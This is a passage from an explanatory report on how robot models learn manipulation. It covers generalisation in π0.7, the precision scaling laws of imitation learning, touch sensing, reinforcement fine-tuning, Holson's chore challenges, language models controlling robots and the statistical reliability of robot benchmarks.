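These results weaken the argument that robots need far more examples than people to learn anything new. But the tasks were short and simple, and skills learned from one demonstration were less robust than those learned by fine-tuning. The 59% success rate is also lower than that of a person shown how to open a jar. Since the tasks resembled everyday activities, related movements may have been common in the training data.

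### Recombination or recall

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data. The best-known was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a reasonable attempt when given a one-sentence instruction, but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The company then used the instructions from several coached attempts to train a second model to give them automatically. With instructions from this model, the robot did the task about as well as with live coaching, although nobody had ever steered it through the movements.

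The coaching supplied the plan, which is a large part of what makes a task new. The robot still had to work out how to grip an unfamiliar drawer, and earlier models from the same company mostly failed even with coaching. In some tests, an image model with 14 billion weights, trained on data from the web, also generated pictures of the next intermediate goal for π0.7. These pictures improved its results on the coached tasks.

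Engineers at Physical Intelligence searched the training data for where the robot might have learned about air fryers. They found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some of a different robot arm in the public dataset DROID. They considered all of these quite different from the new task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this, pointing out that the arm in the DROID video opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to putting in a sweet potato.

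Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model, because such a large dataset may contain related actions under another label or in the middle of a different task. They accept that the model may be "remixing" what it has seen, but argue that this is what generalising by combination means, and that the user gets a working robot either way.

If the model recombines familiar movements, it can handle a huge number of tasks, but only those whose parts appear somewhere in its data, and if it mostly recalls close matches, it can handle far fewer. The cleanest test would be to delete every air fryer recording from the training data, retrain the model and try the air fryer task again.

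Other results suggest that robot models can combine learned skills in new ways, but less reliably than they perform familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. In simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of single-step tasks, 57% of longer tasks it had trained on and 32% of new combinations. The next best model completed 15% of the new combinations.

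The gap in the data is clearer in π0.7's laundry test. Physical Intelligence had recorded a great deal of folding with small, light arms, but none with a pair of large industrial UR5e arms. π0.7 folded T-shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of steering robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the same task.

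In the recordings, operators of the small arms tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 held the large gripper vertically, which suits the large arms better. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot body to another, and it means that developers can record with cheap robots and use the skill on expensive ones. But folding shirts was one of the model's most practised tasks, so the test provides little evidence about learning a new one. The operators would also have improved after a few shirts, while π0.7 would have stayed at 80% without further training.

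### Variety and repetition

If models recombine what they have seen, the number of different situations in the data should matter more than the number of hours. Ai and colleagues tested this by training one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. Removing the varied data made the model much worse at short new tasks, while removing a random 20% made much less difference.

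Zheng and colleagues cite a similar result by Hu and colleagues, who found that a robot's success in unfamiliar settings rose roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in its training data. Extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stopped helping. A team recording 1,000 demonstrations would therefore do better to record 50 in each of 20 kitchens than all 1,000 in one. Generalist AI, which has more data than anyone else in this comparison, also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. These findings support Billard's complaint about extra copies of the same book. They also suggest recording in many places as a remedy, which hand-held grippers make inexpensive. Xiaomi (2026) reports that its recordings cover more than 1,700 scenarios.

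Varied data also varies in quality, and a model that copies all of it will copy the clumsy attempts too. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then asked the model for fast, top-quality work when they ran the robot. To test the labels, they sorted their laundry recordings by quality and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without the labels. The robot kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but it could get worse when they added them without labels.

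Even a large dataset can leave surprising gaps in what a model can do. Zholus and colleagues compared their world model with π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7 that its developers had fine-tuned on DROID. π0.5 succeeded 53% of the time when asked to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but never when asked only to lift an object, even though the first task includes lifting. They suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in the data.

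## Fine assembly and the sense of touch

A robot can be a centimetre off when it puts a shoe away, but not when it plugs something into a socket. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many more demonstrations a robot needs as a task allows less error. They worked in a simulator, where they could tighten the tolerance without changing anything else. All the runs used one imitation learning method, which turns random noise into movements much as flow matching does. More than 100 training runs covered three tasks: pushing a square peg into a hole with 4 to 10 mm of clearance, stacking two slender blocks, and rolling a ball through a distant target.

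### The price of a millimetre

At each tolerance, failures fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the tolerance. For the peg, it was 0.72 with 10 mm of clearance and 0.19 with 4 mm. Cutting failures tenfold therefore takes about 25 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and about 180,000 times as many at 4 mm.

A second law gives the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate:

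log N = m/(P − c) + n

P is the allowed tolerance, c is the finest tolerance the system can reach, and m and n are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the fraction m/(P − c) grows without limit. For the peg at a 90% success rate, m = 28.62, n = 7.42 and c = 2.35 mm. The fraction is 28.62/7.65 = 3.74 at 10 mm and 28.62/2.65 = 10.80 at 5 mm, a difference of 7.06.

With natural logarithms, halving the clearance would multiply the demonstrations by e^7.06, or about 1,200. Xu and colleagues don't state the base, but the constants they give for their two laws agree only if it is 2. At 4 mm, for example, the second law puts log N at 24.8. The first law gives 24.6 in base 2 but only 19.2 with natural logarithms. The right factor is therefore 2^7.06, or about 130, which is still a great deal for 5 mm. The constants imply these figures for the peg:

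| Clearance | Exponent | Success with 2,000 demonstrations | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 86% | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 74% | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 59% | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 50% | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 40% | 29 million |

The last column is mostly extrapolation. Xu and colleagues list dataset sizes from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so 305,000 is about 150 times the largest. They often had to extend the first law beyond their data to fit the second, so the second law's near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks. They also did only one training run for each combination of tolerance and dataset size. The success rates at 2,000 demonstrations are much more reliable, and they already show the problem. Even 4 mm is a generous gap for factory assembly, which often works to fractions of a millimetre.

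### A limit that moves

The limit c is not a property of the peg and the hole. Xu and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and fitted the law again:

| System | Finest reachable tolerance c |
|---|---|
| Standard (fixed camera and wrist camera) | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| With a more direct demonstrator | 1.27 mm |
| With less variation in the task | 1.00 mm |

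The demonstrators were programs that knew the exact position of every object. The standard, more cautious program made two extra alignment moves at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 mm of clearance. The direct program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only the successful recordings. The network learned better from the direct program's recordings. In the cautious recordings, almost the same picture of a peg at the hole might come before another adjustment or before the final push, so the picture didn't show which move to copy.

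A network can learn from a correction only if its inputs show what prompted it. The cautious program's extra moves were part of its routine, so they mostly added ambiguity. The result therefore only seems to contradict the theory of imitation learning, in which recordings that include corrections are especially useful.

Xu and colleagues don't report whether m and n stayed the same, but if they did, the direct demonstrator would cut the demonstrations needed at 5 mm from 305,000 to about 35,000, and removing the wrist camera would raise them to about 5 billion. A team stuck near its limit would therefore do better to change its camera setup or how it gives demonstrations before recording more of the same. This counts against the idea that data alone is enough, but not against neural networks, since the improved system is still a network that learns from examples.

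Better sensors can't remove every limit. In the ball task, the network received exact positions instead of pictures, and c was still 20.3 mm. Performance also didn't improve regularly with more data until the researchers enlarged the network, much as Generalist AI's smallest models had stalled.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks thinks that most robots lack a sensor far more important than a second camera. In September 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, criticised Tesla and the robot maker Figure for planning to teach humanoid robots manual skills from video of people at work. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such robots to match human workers within decades. (His own company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.)

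His argument extends his reply to Sutton. Deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he wrote, because engineers already knew how to prepare those signals. Speech recognition systems usually split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to compress calls. Listeners could still understand the words, so the engineers knew the compressed signal kept everything necessary. People could likewise understand camera images and written text. But nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it to another person and play it back, so nobody knows what a good dataset of touch should contain.

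Brooks draws his evidence from research on human hands. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

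But she did light the match. One reader commented that someone who suddenly loses a sense is a poor guide to what a system could learn without ever having it. Another mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for factory work or nursing. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise the things inside and pull out the right one. The bag example is a stronger argument than the match because it depends on information that a camera outside the bag can't capture.

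### What no training can recover

As in the example of the closed box of books, no amount of training recovers information that the sensors never captured. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, turned this principle into a formula. Let R be the best success rate a robot could achieve with no sensors, and I the number of bits of information that its sensors provide about the situation. For a single decision, the success rate p must then satisfy

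p·log₂(p/R) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − R)) ≤ I

whenever p is above R. Suppose a robot's fingers hide a plug that is equally likely to be the right way up or upside down. A blind guess is right half the time, so R = 0.5. If the camera provides no information about the plug, I = 0 and no controller can beat 50%. Half a bit allows at most 89%, and a success rate of 99% takes at least 0.92 bits.

Majumdar and colleagues extended the result to longer tasks. They cited Tesla's reliance on cameras as motivation, but calculated limits only for much simpler problems, such as catching a falling object.

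The formula also shows why a robot with poor sensors can sometimes do well. If one fixed sequence of movements works in nearly every case, R is already high and the robot needs little information. A robot can also get information by acting. Nearly all robots measure the positions of their joints, so even one with no sensors in its fingers can detect an obstacle when it pushes a plug forward and its arm stops. Brooks is right that video leaves out touch, but how much this matters depends on how much the task needs touch and what else the robot can measure.

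### Adding touch sensors

The cleanest comparison comes from the Toyota Research Institute. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, attached a cheap pressure pad to each finger of a gripper and recorded about 200 successful demonstrations per task. They then trained networks on the same demonstrations with and without the wrist camera and the pads. All the networks also had pictures from two other cameras. Each one made 60 attempts per task:

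| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped most with the bag, as Brooks would expect. It made no difference when the robot placed a rigid block that the cameras could see well. For the plug, the gap between touch alone and the wrist camera alone could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues used one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per network. They don't know why adding the wrist camera to touch lowered two of the scores. Even with both touch and the wrist camera, the robot failed to insert the plug half the time, so touch is not enough by itself.

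Other experiments show larger gains. For tight electrical connectors, *ContactDP* (2026) reports success rates of 40% to 70% with vision alone, 87% to 93% with added force sensing and 96% to 100% with touch as well. Most of the improvement came from force sensing, which is simpler than imitating skin. In *TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, every sensor improved plug insertion, but one made the robot worse at picking up and placing objects. Touch also helped robots lift objects whose weight they couldn't judge by sight.

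Touch also helps large robot models, though not automatically. In *TacMind* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 5% of attempts to insert a USB connector or a plug, while a model with touch succeeded in 45% of attempts with the connector and 55% with the plug. But when Niu, Liu and colleagues simply fed touch readings to π0.5 in *T-Rex* (2026), its average score on 12 delicate tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb and moving an egg, fell from 17% to 6%. A hundred demonstrations per task were probably too few for the model to learn what the new input meant.

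Their model, T-Rex, scored 65%. It was trained first on about 23,000 hours of video of people at work, without touch data, then on 100 hours of robot recordings that included touch. A large network plans each short movement, and a smaller one uses new touch readings to revise the plan several times while the robot carries it out. Zheng and colleagues' EgoScale model, which was also trained on video but did not use touch data, scored 35%. Part of that gap may come from T-Rex's extra robot data. Two small models that used touch data but had no large-scale pretraining scored 3% and 6%.

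These scores partly support both Brooks and the companies he criticised. The robot failed most of these tasks with video alone, but it got much further than it did with touch alone. Brooks may be right that nobody has a standard way to record touch, yet 100 hours of imperfect recordings were useful. If that holds for other tasks, developers won't need 100,000 years of touch data.

### Touch inferred from video

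Some researchers are trying to add touch data to videos that lack it. In *EgoTac* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), people wore a head camera and gloves with 264 force sensors while they folded clothes, wiped tables and opened doors. A network then learned to predict the forces from the images. On similar recordings, its average error was below 0.06 newtons at points where the hand was touching something. But the correlation between predicted and measured force over time was only about 0.5, so the predictions captured roughly a quarter of the variation. *Dex-X* (2026) instead replays the hand movements in a simulator, which calculates the missing forces, with the usual errors of simulated contact.

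Neither method gets around the limit on information. A network can learn something about force from visual clues such as a squashed sponge or a whitened fingertip, and it can learn how hard people usually grip a jar. But it can't detect from a picture that a particular jar is greasier than it looks. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026), robots using cameras and imagined touch recovered much of the benefit of real touch sensors. The imagined touch came entirely from the camera images, so the useful information must already have been in them, and training with real touch had taught the network where to find it.

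Touch sensors wear out. The newsletter Second Thoughts reports that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none of these fingertips can withstand heavy use. EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* adds that sensor readings drift with wear, so the software must keep recalibrating them. Yang and colleagues' cheap pads gave different readings after each replacement. A network trained on data from one pad may therefore face a distribution shift whenever someone fits a new one.

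### Practice on the real robot

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence showed that a robot without touch sensors could learn very precise work by practising. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The four tasks were driving a 3 mm screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Driving the screw requires precision finer than a millimetre. The tip of the screwdriver is about 10 cm from the robot's grip, so tilting the wrist by one degree moves the tip by 1.7 mm.

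Reinforcement learning from scratch would take far too many attempts, so the method starts from a large robot model and improves only the hardest few seconds of each task:

1. The team fine-tunes the large model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, then freezes its weights. An added network learns to compress the model's internal activations into one short list of numbers, the "RL token".
2. Two small networks receive this list and the robot's joint or gripper position. One of them, the critic, estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success.
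3. The other, the actor, takes the movement ã that the large model proposes and edits it into a new movement a. Training adjusts the actor to maximise Q(a) − β‖a − ã‖², where Q is the critic's estimate and β is a penalty for straying from the proposal.
4. The robot tries the movement, a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and both small networks learn from the result.

The robot made 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, producing 15 minutes to 5 hours of data. On a difficult version of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The large model could already insert the Ethernet cable fairly reliably, and the main gain on that task was speed. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the median insertion time fell from 228 control steps (about 4.6 seconds) to 66 (about 1.3 seconds). Expert operators steering the robot took 2.9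 seconds, and half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any of their demonstrations.

The robot also learned a technique that nobody had shown it. When the connector caught on the edge of the port, the original model backed away and tried again. The trained robot kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slipped in. Wiggling works for many small misalignments, so the robot doesn't need to identify the exact one. In Majumdar and colleagues' terms, the robot had found movements that succeed with less information.

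This is the strongest reply to the idea that precision requires touch or an impossible number of demonstrations. Brooks's essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess that robots taught by demonstration were precise to about 1 to 3 cm. Six months later, a robot with three cameras was driving small screws. The precision law doesn't cover this kind of learning, because Xu and colleagues tested only imitation. A robot that practises can do better than its demonstrators, whose habits helped cause the limit c.

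But a robot that fails with one screw in three is not ready for a factory. It did worse on the whole task, because small errors in picking up the tool carried over into the final step. A person also had to judge every attempt, sometimes step in, and decide when to switch to the small networks, though the robot can learn to make that last decision itself. Such supervision, like the hour of data GEN-1 needs for each task, is more practical in a factory than in a home.

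## Household chores and independent tests of robots

Physical Intelligence chose the screw and the plugs for its own experiment, and Generalist AI chose the boxes and phones that GEN-1 packed. A company that sets its own test can keep looking until it finds a task that suits its robot. Results are stronger evidence when an outsider sets the task, especially if the outsider picked it because it looked too hard for current robots.

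### Fifteen chores

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 chores for robots. The chores are divided into doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs, with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal in each group. Holson filmed himself doing them. To win a medal, a robot had to do the chore by itself in one uncut video at normal speed, taking at most ten times as long as Holson took.

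Holson thought robots were already good at folding laundry because it suited imitation learning, which was working for activities of 10 to 30 seconds. In his view, folding needs little force and no finger movements beyond opening and closing the grip, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. He therefore looked for chores that seemed to need abilities those robots lacked. He thought spreading peanut butter would take force sensing, and that turning a sock inside out or using a key would take a hand with several fingers.

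Holson told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had expected the hardest chores to last a year or a year and a half. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed a robot doing ten of the others. It made a peanut butter sandwich, used a dog poop bag and won three golds, for passing through a self-closing door, unlocking a lock and washing a greasy pan. It also peeled an orange with a metal tool, which the rules forbid. (Some reports count 11 chores, probably because they include the orange.)

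Sunday Robotics took the medal for rolling up matched socks. That left three tasks: going through a second kind of self-closing door, peeling an orange without a tool, and turning a dress shirt right side out, buttoning it and hanging it up. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't do the shirt task because its gripper didn't fit inside the sleeve, and more training data can't fix that. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a Chinese company's robot has since peeled an orange and completed the key and sock tasks.

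The company fine-tuned its latest model separately for each chore, usually on less than nine hours of data. For the sock it used 176 successful examples, which took about eight hours to record. On average the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a chore. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the chores.

A success rate of 52% is more than enough for this contest, because a robot that succeeds half the time will almost certainly produce at least one good video in five attempts. Even a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing one in 50 attempts. A medal therefore shows that a network can learn the chore, which is the second of the four meanings of "can solve", but it is very little evidence of reliability.

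It is still good evidence for the optimists. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on the same chores, without pretraining on robot data, the model never succeeded and got 9% of the way on average. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026) quotes Holson conceding that he had also been wrong about the equipment, since the robot did everything with cameras and pincer grippers. He told Scientific American that apparently "you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works". A camera close to the gripper can show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the network can infer the force from that. This weakens Brooks's argument about touch for chores where the effects of force are visible, but not for chores where they are hidden, as when the hand is inside an opaque bag.

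Holson's main reservation was that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. To him, each step towards generality seemed to take ten times as much data. If so, the eight hours of data for one sock would become 80 for socks in general and 800 for socks in any room. Collecting that much data is practical for one chore, but less so for every chore in a house.

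### A harder list

In January 2026 Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, set 15 new tasks:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up spilled ketchup | Hammer in a nail | Throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback | Sort a poker hand |
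| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and buckle up |

Several of these tasks need speed, unlike those on the first list. An egg tossed from a metre away is in the air for roughly half a second. A model like π0.7 receives new images only every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so it would see the egg only once or twice. The rubbish and fried egg tasks are hard because they have many steps, although neither takes a person more than five minutes. One uncorrected error can ruin the run, and the robot must remember what it has already done. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes by compressing its earlier observations into text. The duvet cover task takes a long time even for people, and ten times Holson's own time is 46 minutes.

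Seven months after the list came out, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks, and nobody appears to have claimed one by December 2026. It is unclear how much this shows about the tasks' difficulty. Companies may have been busy with paying work, and there are no customers for a robot that throws a yo-yo. But Physical Intelligence described its work on its ten chores as less than a focused research project. If a side project could finish most of the first list in under four months, eleven months without a claimed solution suggest that the second list is much harder.

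### The same arm with a person at the controls

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), short for Physical AI Leaderboard, tests how robots compare with workers, which a video can't show. It uses one simple job, moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. The four models in the first tests all trained on the same 449 recordings, about 13 hours in total. A scheduler picks the next model at random and the operator doesn't know which one is running, so a preference for one model can't influence when the operator presses the stop button.

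A person also does the job by steering the same arm remotely. This is the test's best feature, because it shows that the arm and gripper can physically do whatever the person manages. The gap between the person's results and the robot's own comes mostly from the network, though the person may also see the scene better than the cameras do.

The May 2026 results use the average time per item, with each item capped at 240 seconds. An item the robot loses for good counts as 240 seconds. If a robot moves nine items in 20 seconds each and drops the tenth on the floor, its average is (9 × 20 + 240)/10 = 42 seconds, so one drop more than doubles the average. "Human-relative throughput" is the person's average time divided by the model's, calculated for each object and then averaged over all four.

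The person needed 10.5 seconds per item. The two best models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, needed about 77 seconds per item and reached 13.8% and 13.3% of human throughput. The weakest of the four models, SmolVLA, reached 6.4%, and the operator had to trigger a safety stop in almost a fifth of its runs.

On the leaderboard in November 2026, a person operating the robot remotely reached 94.7% reliability, while the best model worked faster but reached 71.2%. These measures differ from those used in May, so they don't show how much the models had improved since then. If reliability here is the share of operations that go right, the model still went wrong more than five times as often as a person operating the same robot. Each of the models in May had also practised this job for hours with the same objects used in the test.

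### Tasks that evaluators make up

In another test, evaluators gave WALL-OSS-1.0, a robot model from the Chinese company X Square Robot, 312 tasks of their own choosing, and it succeeded on 55.1% of them. That is close to Physical Intelligence's 52% on Holson's chores, but WALL-OSS had no training on the particular tasks. However, evaluators who make up tasks for a tabletop robot arm probably tend to choose short ones, such as putting one object inside another, so WALL-OSS would be unlikely to reach 55% on Holson's second list.

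In January 2026, Spirit v1.5 led RoboChallenge, which tests models on 30 everyday tasks with real robots, with a success rate of 50.33%. It was the only model above 50%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). Results from different tests can't be pooled, but capable robot models in 2026 often succeeded about half the time on tests their developers didn't control.

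### What happened when chatbots got robot bodies

General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned mainly from text, pictures and code. They control a robot roughly as a programmer would. The model looks at a camera image, writes code or issues a command such as "move the gripper here", then looks at the result and tries again.

GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks from universities including Hong Kong, Berkeley and Tsinghua. Understanding Robots found that Astra excelled at tasks where the hard part was knowing what to do, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise work, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The strongest specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

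With profiles like these, the mixture of tasks decides who wins. Suppose a general-purpose model scores 80% on knowledge tasks and 20% on precise ones, while a robot model scores 30% and 60%. If a share k of the tasks test knowledge, the general-purpose model leads when

80k + 20(1 − k) > 30k + 60(1 − k), or k > 4/9

Astra would win on a set of 42 tasks if 19 of them were knowledge tasks, but lose if only 18 were. RoboDojo's organisers have since split the simulation leaderboard to rank systems like Astra separately from specialised robot models.

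In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic separated the same two abilities by changing how language models were connected to a robot. They tested several models on a simulated arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. In one version, the model chose every movement of the gripper itself and got new pictures and force readings after each one. The best model finished 5.5% of the tasks and many finished none, although newer models were better at reaching and gripping the object before they failed. In another version, the language model supervised a vision-language-action model that moved the arm, and the success rate was far higher.

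Supervision made the robot model somewhat worse at tasks it could already do alone, because the supervisor sometimes overruled good movements. The best supervisors did only a little harm this way, whereas earlier ones had ruined most of what the robot model could do. On tasks that the robot model couldn't do alone, the strongest supervisors improved the result. That fits the air fryer experiment with π0.7, where spoken coaching turned a failed attempt into a decent one.

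Speed is a separate obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that directly balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second, while the language models made one every few seconds even without reasoning first. The researchers paused the simulator between decisions to remove this handicap, but no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up.

The newest test shows the same split between walking and handling. On 25 November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published results for nine language models controlling a simulated humanoid, with a separate controller to keep it upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. Whenever a model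 put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. These models improved without their developers paying much attention to robots. Anthropic said that better results with a robot dog had "emerged from much more general scaling" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

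On the leaderboard for RoboLab, a simulated test run by NVIDIA, however, a system built around a language model succeeded in 86.0% of 3,000 attempts, while the best vision-language-action model succeeded in 49.2%. Part of the gap may come from better inputs, since only the first of these two systems received depth measurements. Even so, a language model with good tools can evidently handle many objects that it would fumble if it had to choose every small movement. This approach fits the "models" side of the Atlanta debate, since ordinary software can calculate geometry.

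A robot's performance can also depend heavily on those tools. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the independent evaluator Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms, which would take a person a few seconds. With its original controls, the model succeeded in five of ten attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost $164 per attempt. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten, and the time fell to four minutes and the cost to about $13 per attempt.

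The tests suggest that the main difficulty in a chore is now handling objects, rather than working out what to do. Models that learned from text can read the page numbers in a paperback and identify an egg as fragile, but they have trouble when the robot has to close its fingers on something, feel or see it start to slip, and correct the grip within a fraction of a second. Levine's remark that people rarely write down what everybody knows about having an arm would explain why text helps so little here. In longer chores, working out what to do is still part of the difficulty. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that he would leave long-range planning to the general AI companies and work on tasks of five to ten minutes. But people often change a plan because of something they notice with their hands, and it isn't obvious that a robot can do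 that if one model plans and another controls its movements.

### Eighteen out of twenty

All these figures need wide margins of error, and most robot papers don't give any. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 well-known papers on robot models and found that a typical result is based on 10 to 20 attempts. None of the 13 gave a confidence interval.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. The developer reports 90%, but the true rate p could be any value for which 18 successes would not be a surprising result. The usual 95% standard is

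|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/20)

which holds for p from about 0.70 to 0.97. At the lower end, a robot with a true rate of 70% gets 14 successes in 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so 18 is a lucky day and no more than that. In terms of failures, the range runs from 3% to 30%. The owner of such a robot doesn't know whether it will break one glass in 33 or one in three.

Small trials are even less reliable for comparing two models than for measuring one. A model that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts looks 20 points weaker than one that succeeds in 18, yet two models that both have a true success rate of 80% would differ by at least that much about one time in six. Measuring a single success rate to within five points takes about 380 attempts, and detecting a five-point difference between two models takes 600 to 1,500 attempts with each. Understanding Robots reports that the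 start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, detecting a five-point difference would take between 11 days and four weeks. Someone usually has to put the objects back after every attempt, and robots overheat and break down.

By this standard the WALL-OSS test is fairly solid. If evaluators gave WALL-OSS one attempt per task, its result of 55.1% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 61%. That interval applies only to tasks like the ones those evaluators thought of.

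Simulators make it practical to run many trials. With 3,000 attempts, the margin of error on RoboLab's leading score is little more than one point. But a precise result can still be wrong if the simulation doesn't match the real world. Fetch Robotics once tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and Understanding Robots quotes the company as saying that the difference had "a huge impact" on performance. Real-world tests can also reveal unexpected problems. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost every surface until the engineers tried it on a very grippy carpet, so they bought many more carpets for testing.

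Small choices by the organisers also affect the results. In the PhAIL tests, Arkhangelskiy found that moving the camera and bin from the same side to opposite sides changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 points, far more than the gap between the top models. The winner also depended on the measure. GR00T moved the largest share of items within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the highest throughput relative to a person, and ACT was the most likely to beat the person's time on a single item, though it also lost more items.

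Training on the test tasks is the hardest problem to correct for, because it is also a legitimate way to build a product. A factory wants a robot that has practised its one job. It becomes a problem when people take the result as a sign of general skill. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, robots that beat the human record over 100 metres ran into a barrier at the end instead of stopping, and one caught fire. Brooks told Scientific American that when people see a machine perform well at one thing, they wrongly credit it with the general competence of a person who could do the same. Holson's chores partly avoided this problem at first because nobody had trained for them. After he published the list, companies collected data for each item.

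Most of the leading American models have not been independently tested. Understanding Robots notes that the American entries on leaderboards such as RoboDojo come almost entirely from organisations that release their models openly, like Nvidia and the Allen Institute. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in 2025, so others can test it. For Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, Skild's S1 and the robots from Figure and 1X, the only public evidence is videos and company posts. Some of these untested models may be far better than anything on the leaderboards.

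### Robots at work and at home

Commercial use is another test, since customers stop paying for a robot that costs more than it saves. In a 2026 review of industrial, household and navigation tasks, Epoch AI found that robots that mainly move around were already used commercially to deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect remote equipment. For most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects, robots were still largely confined to laboratories.

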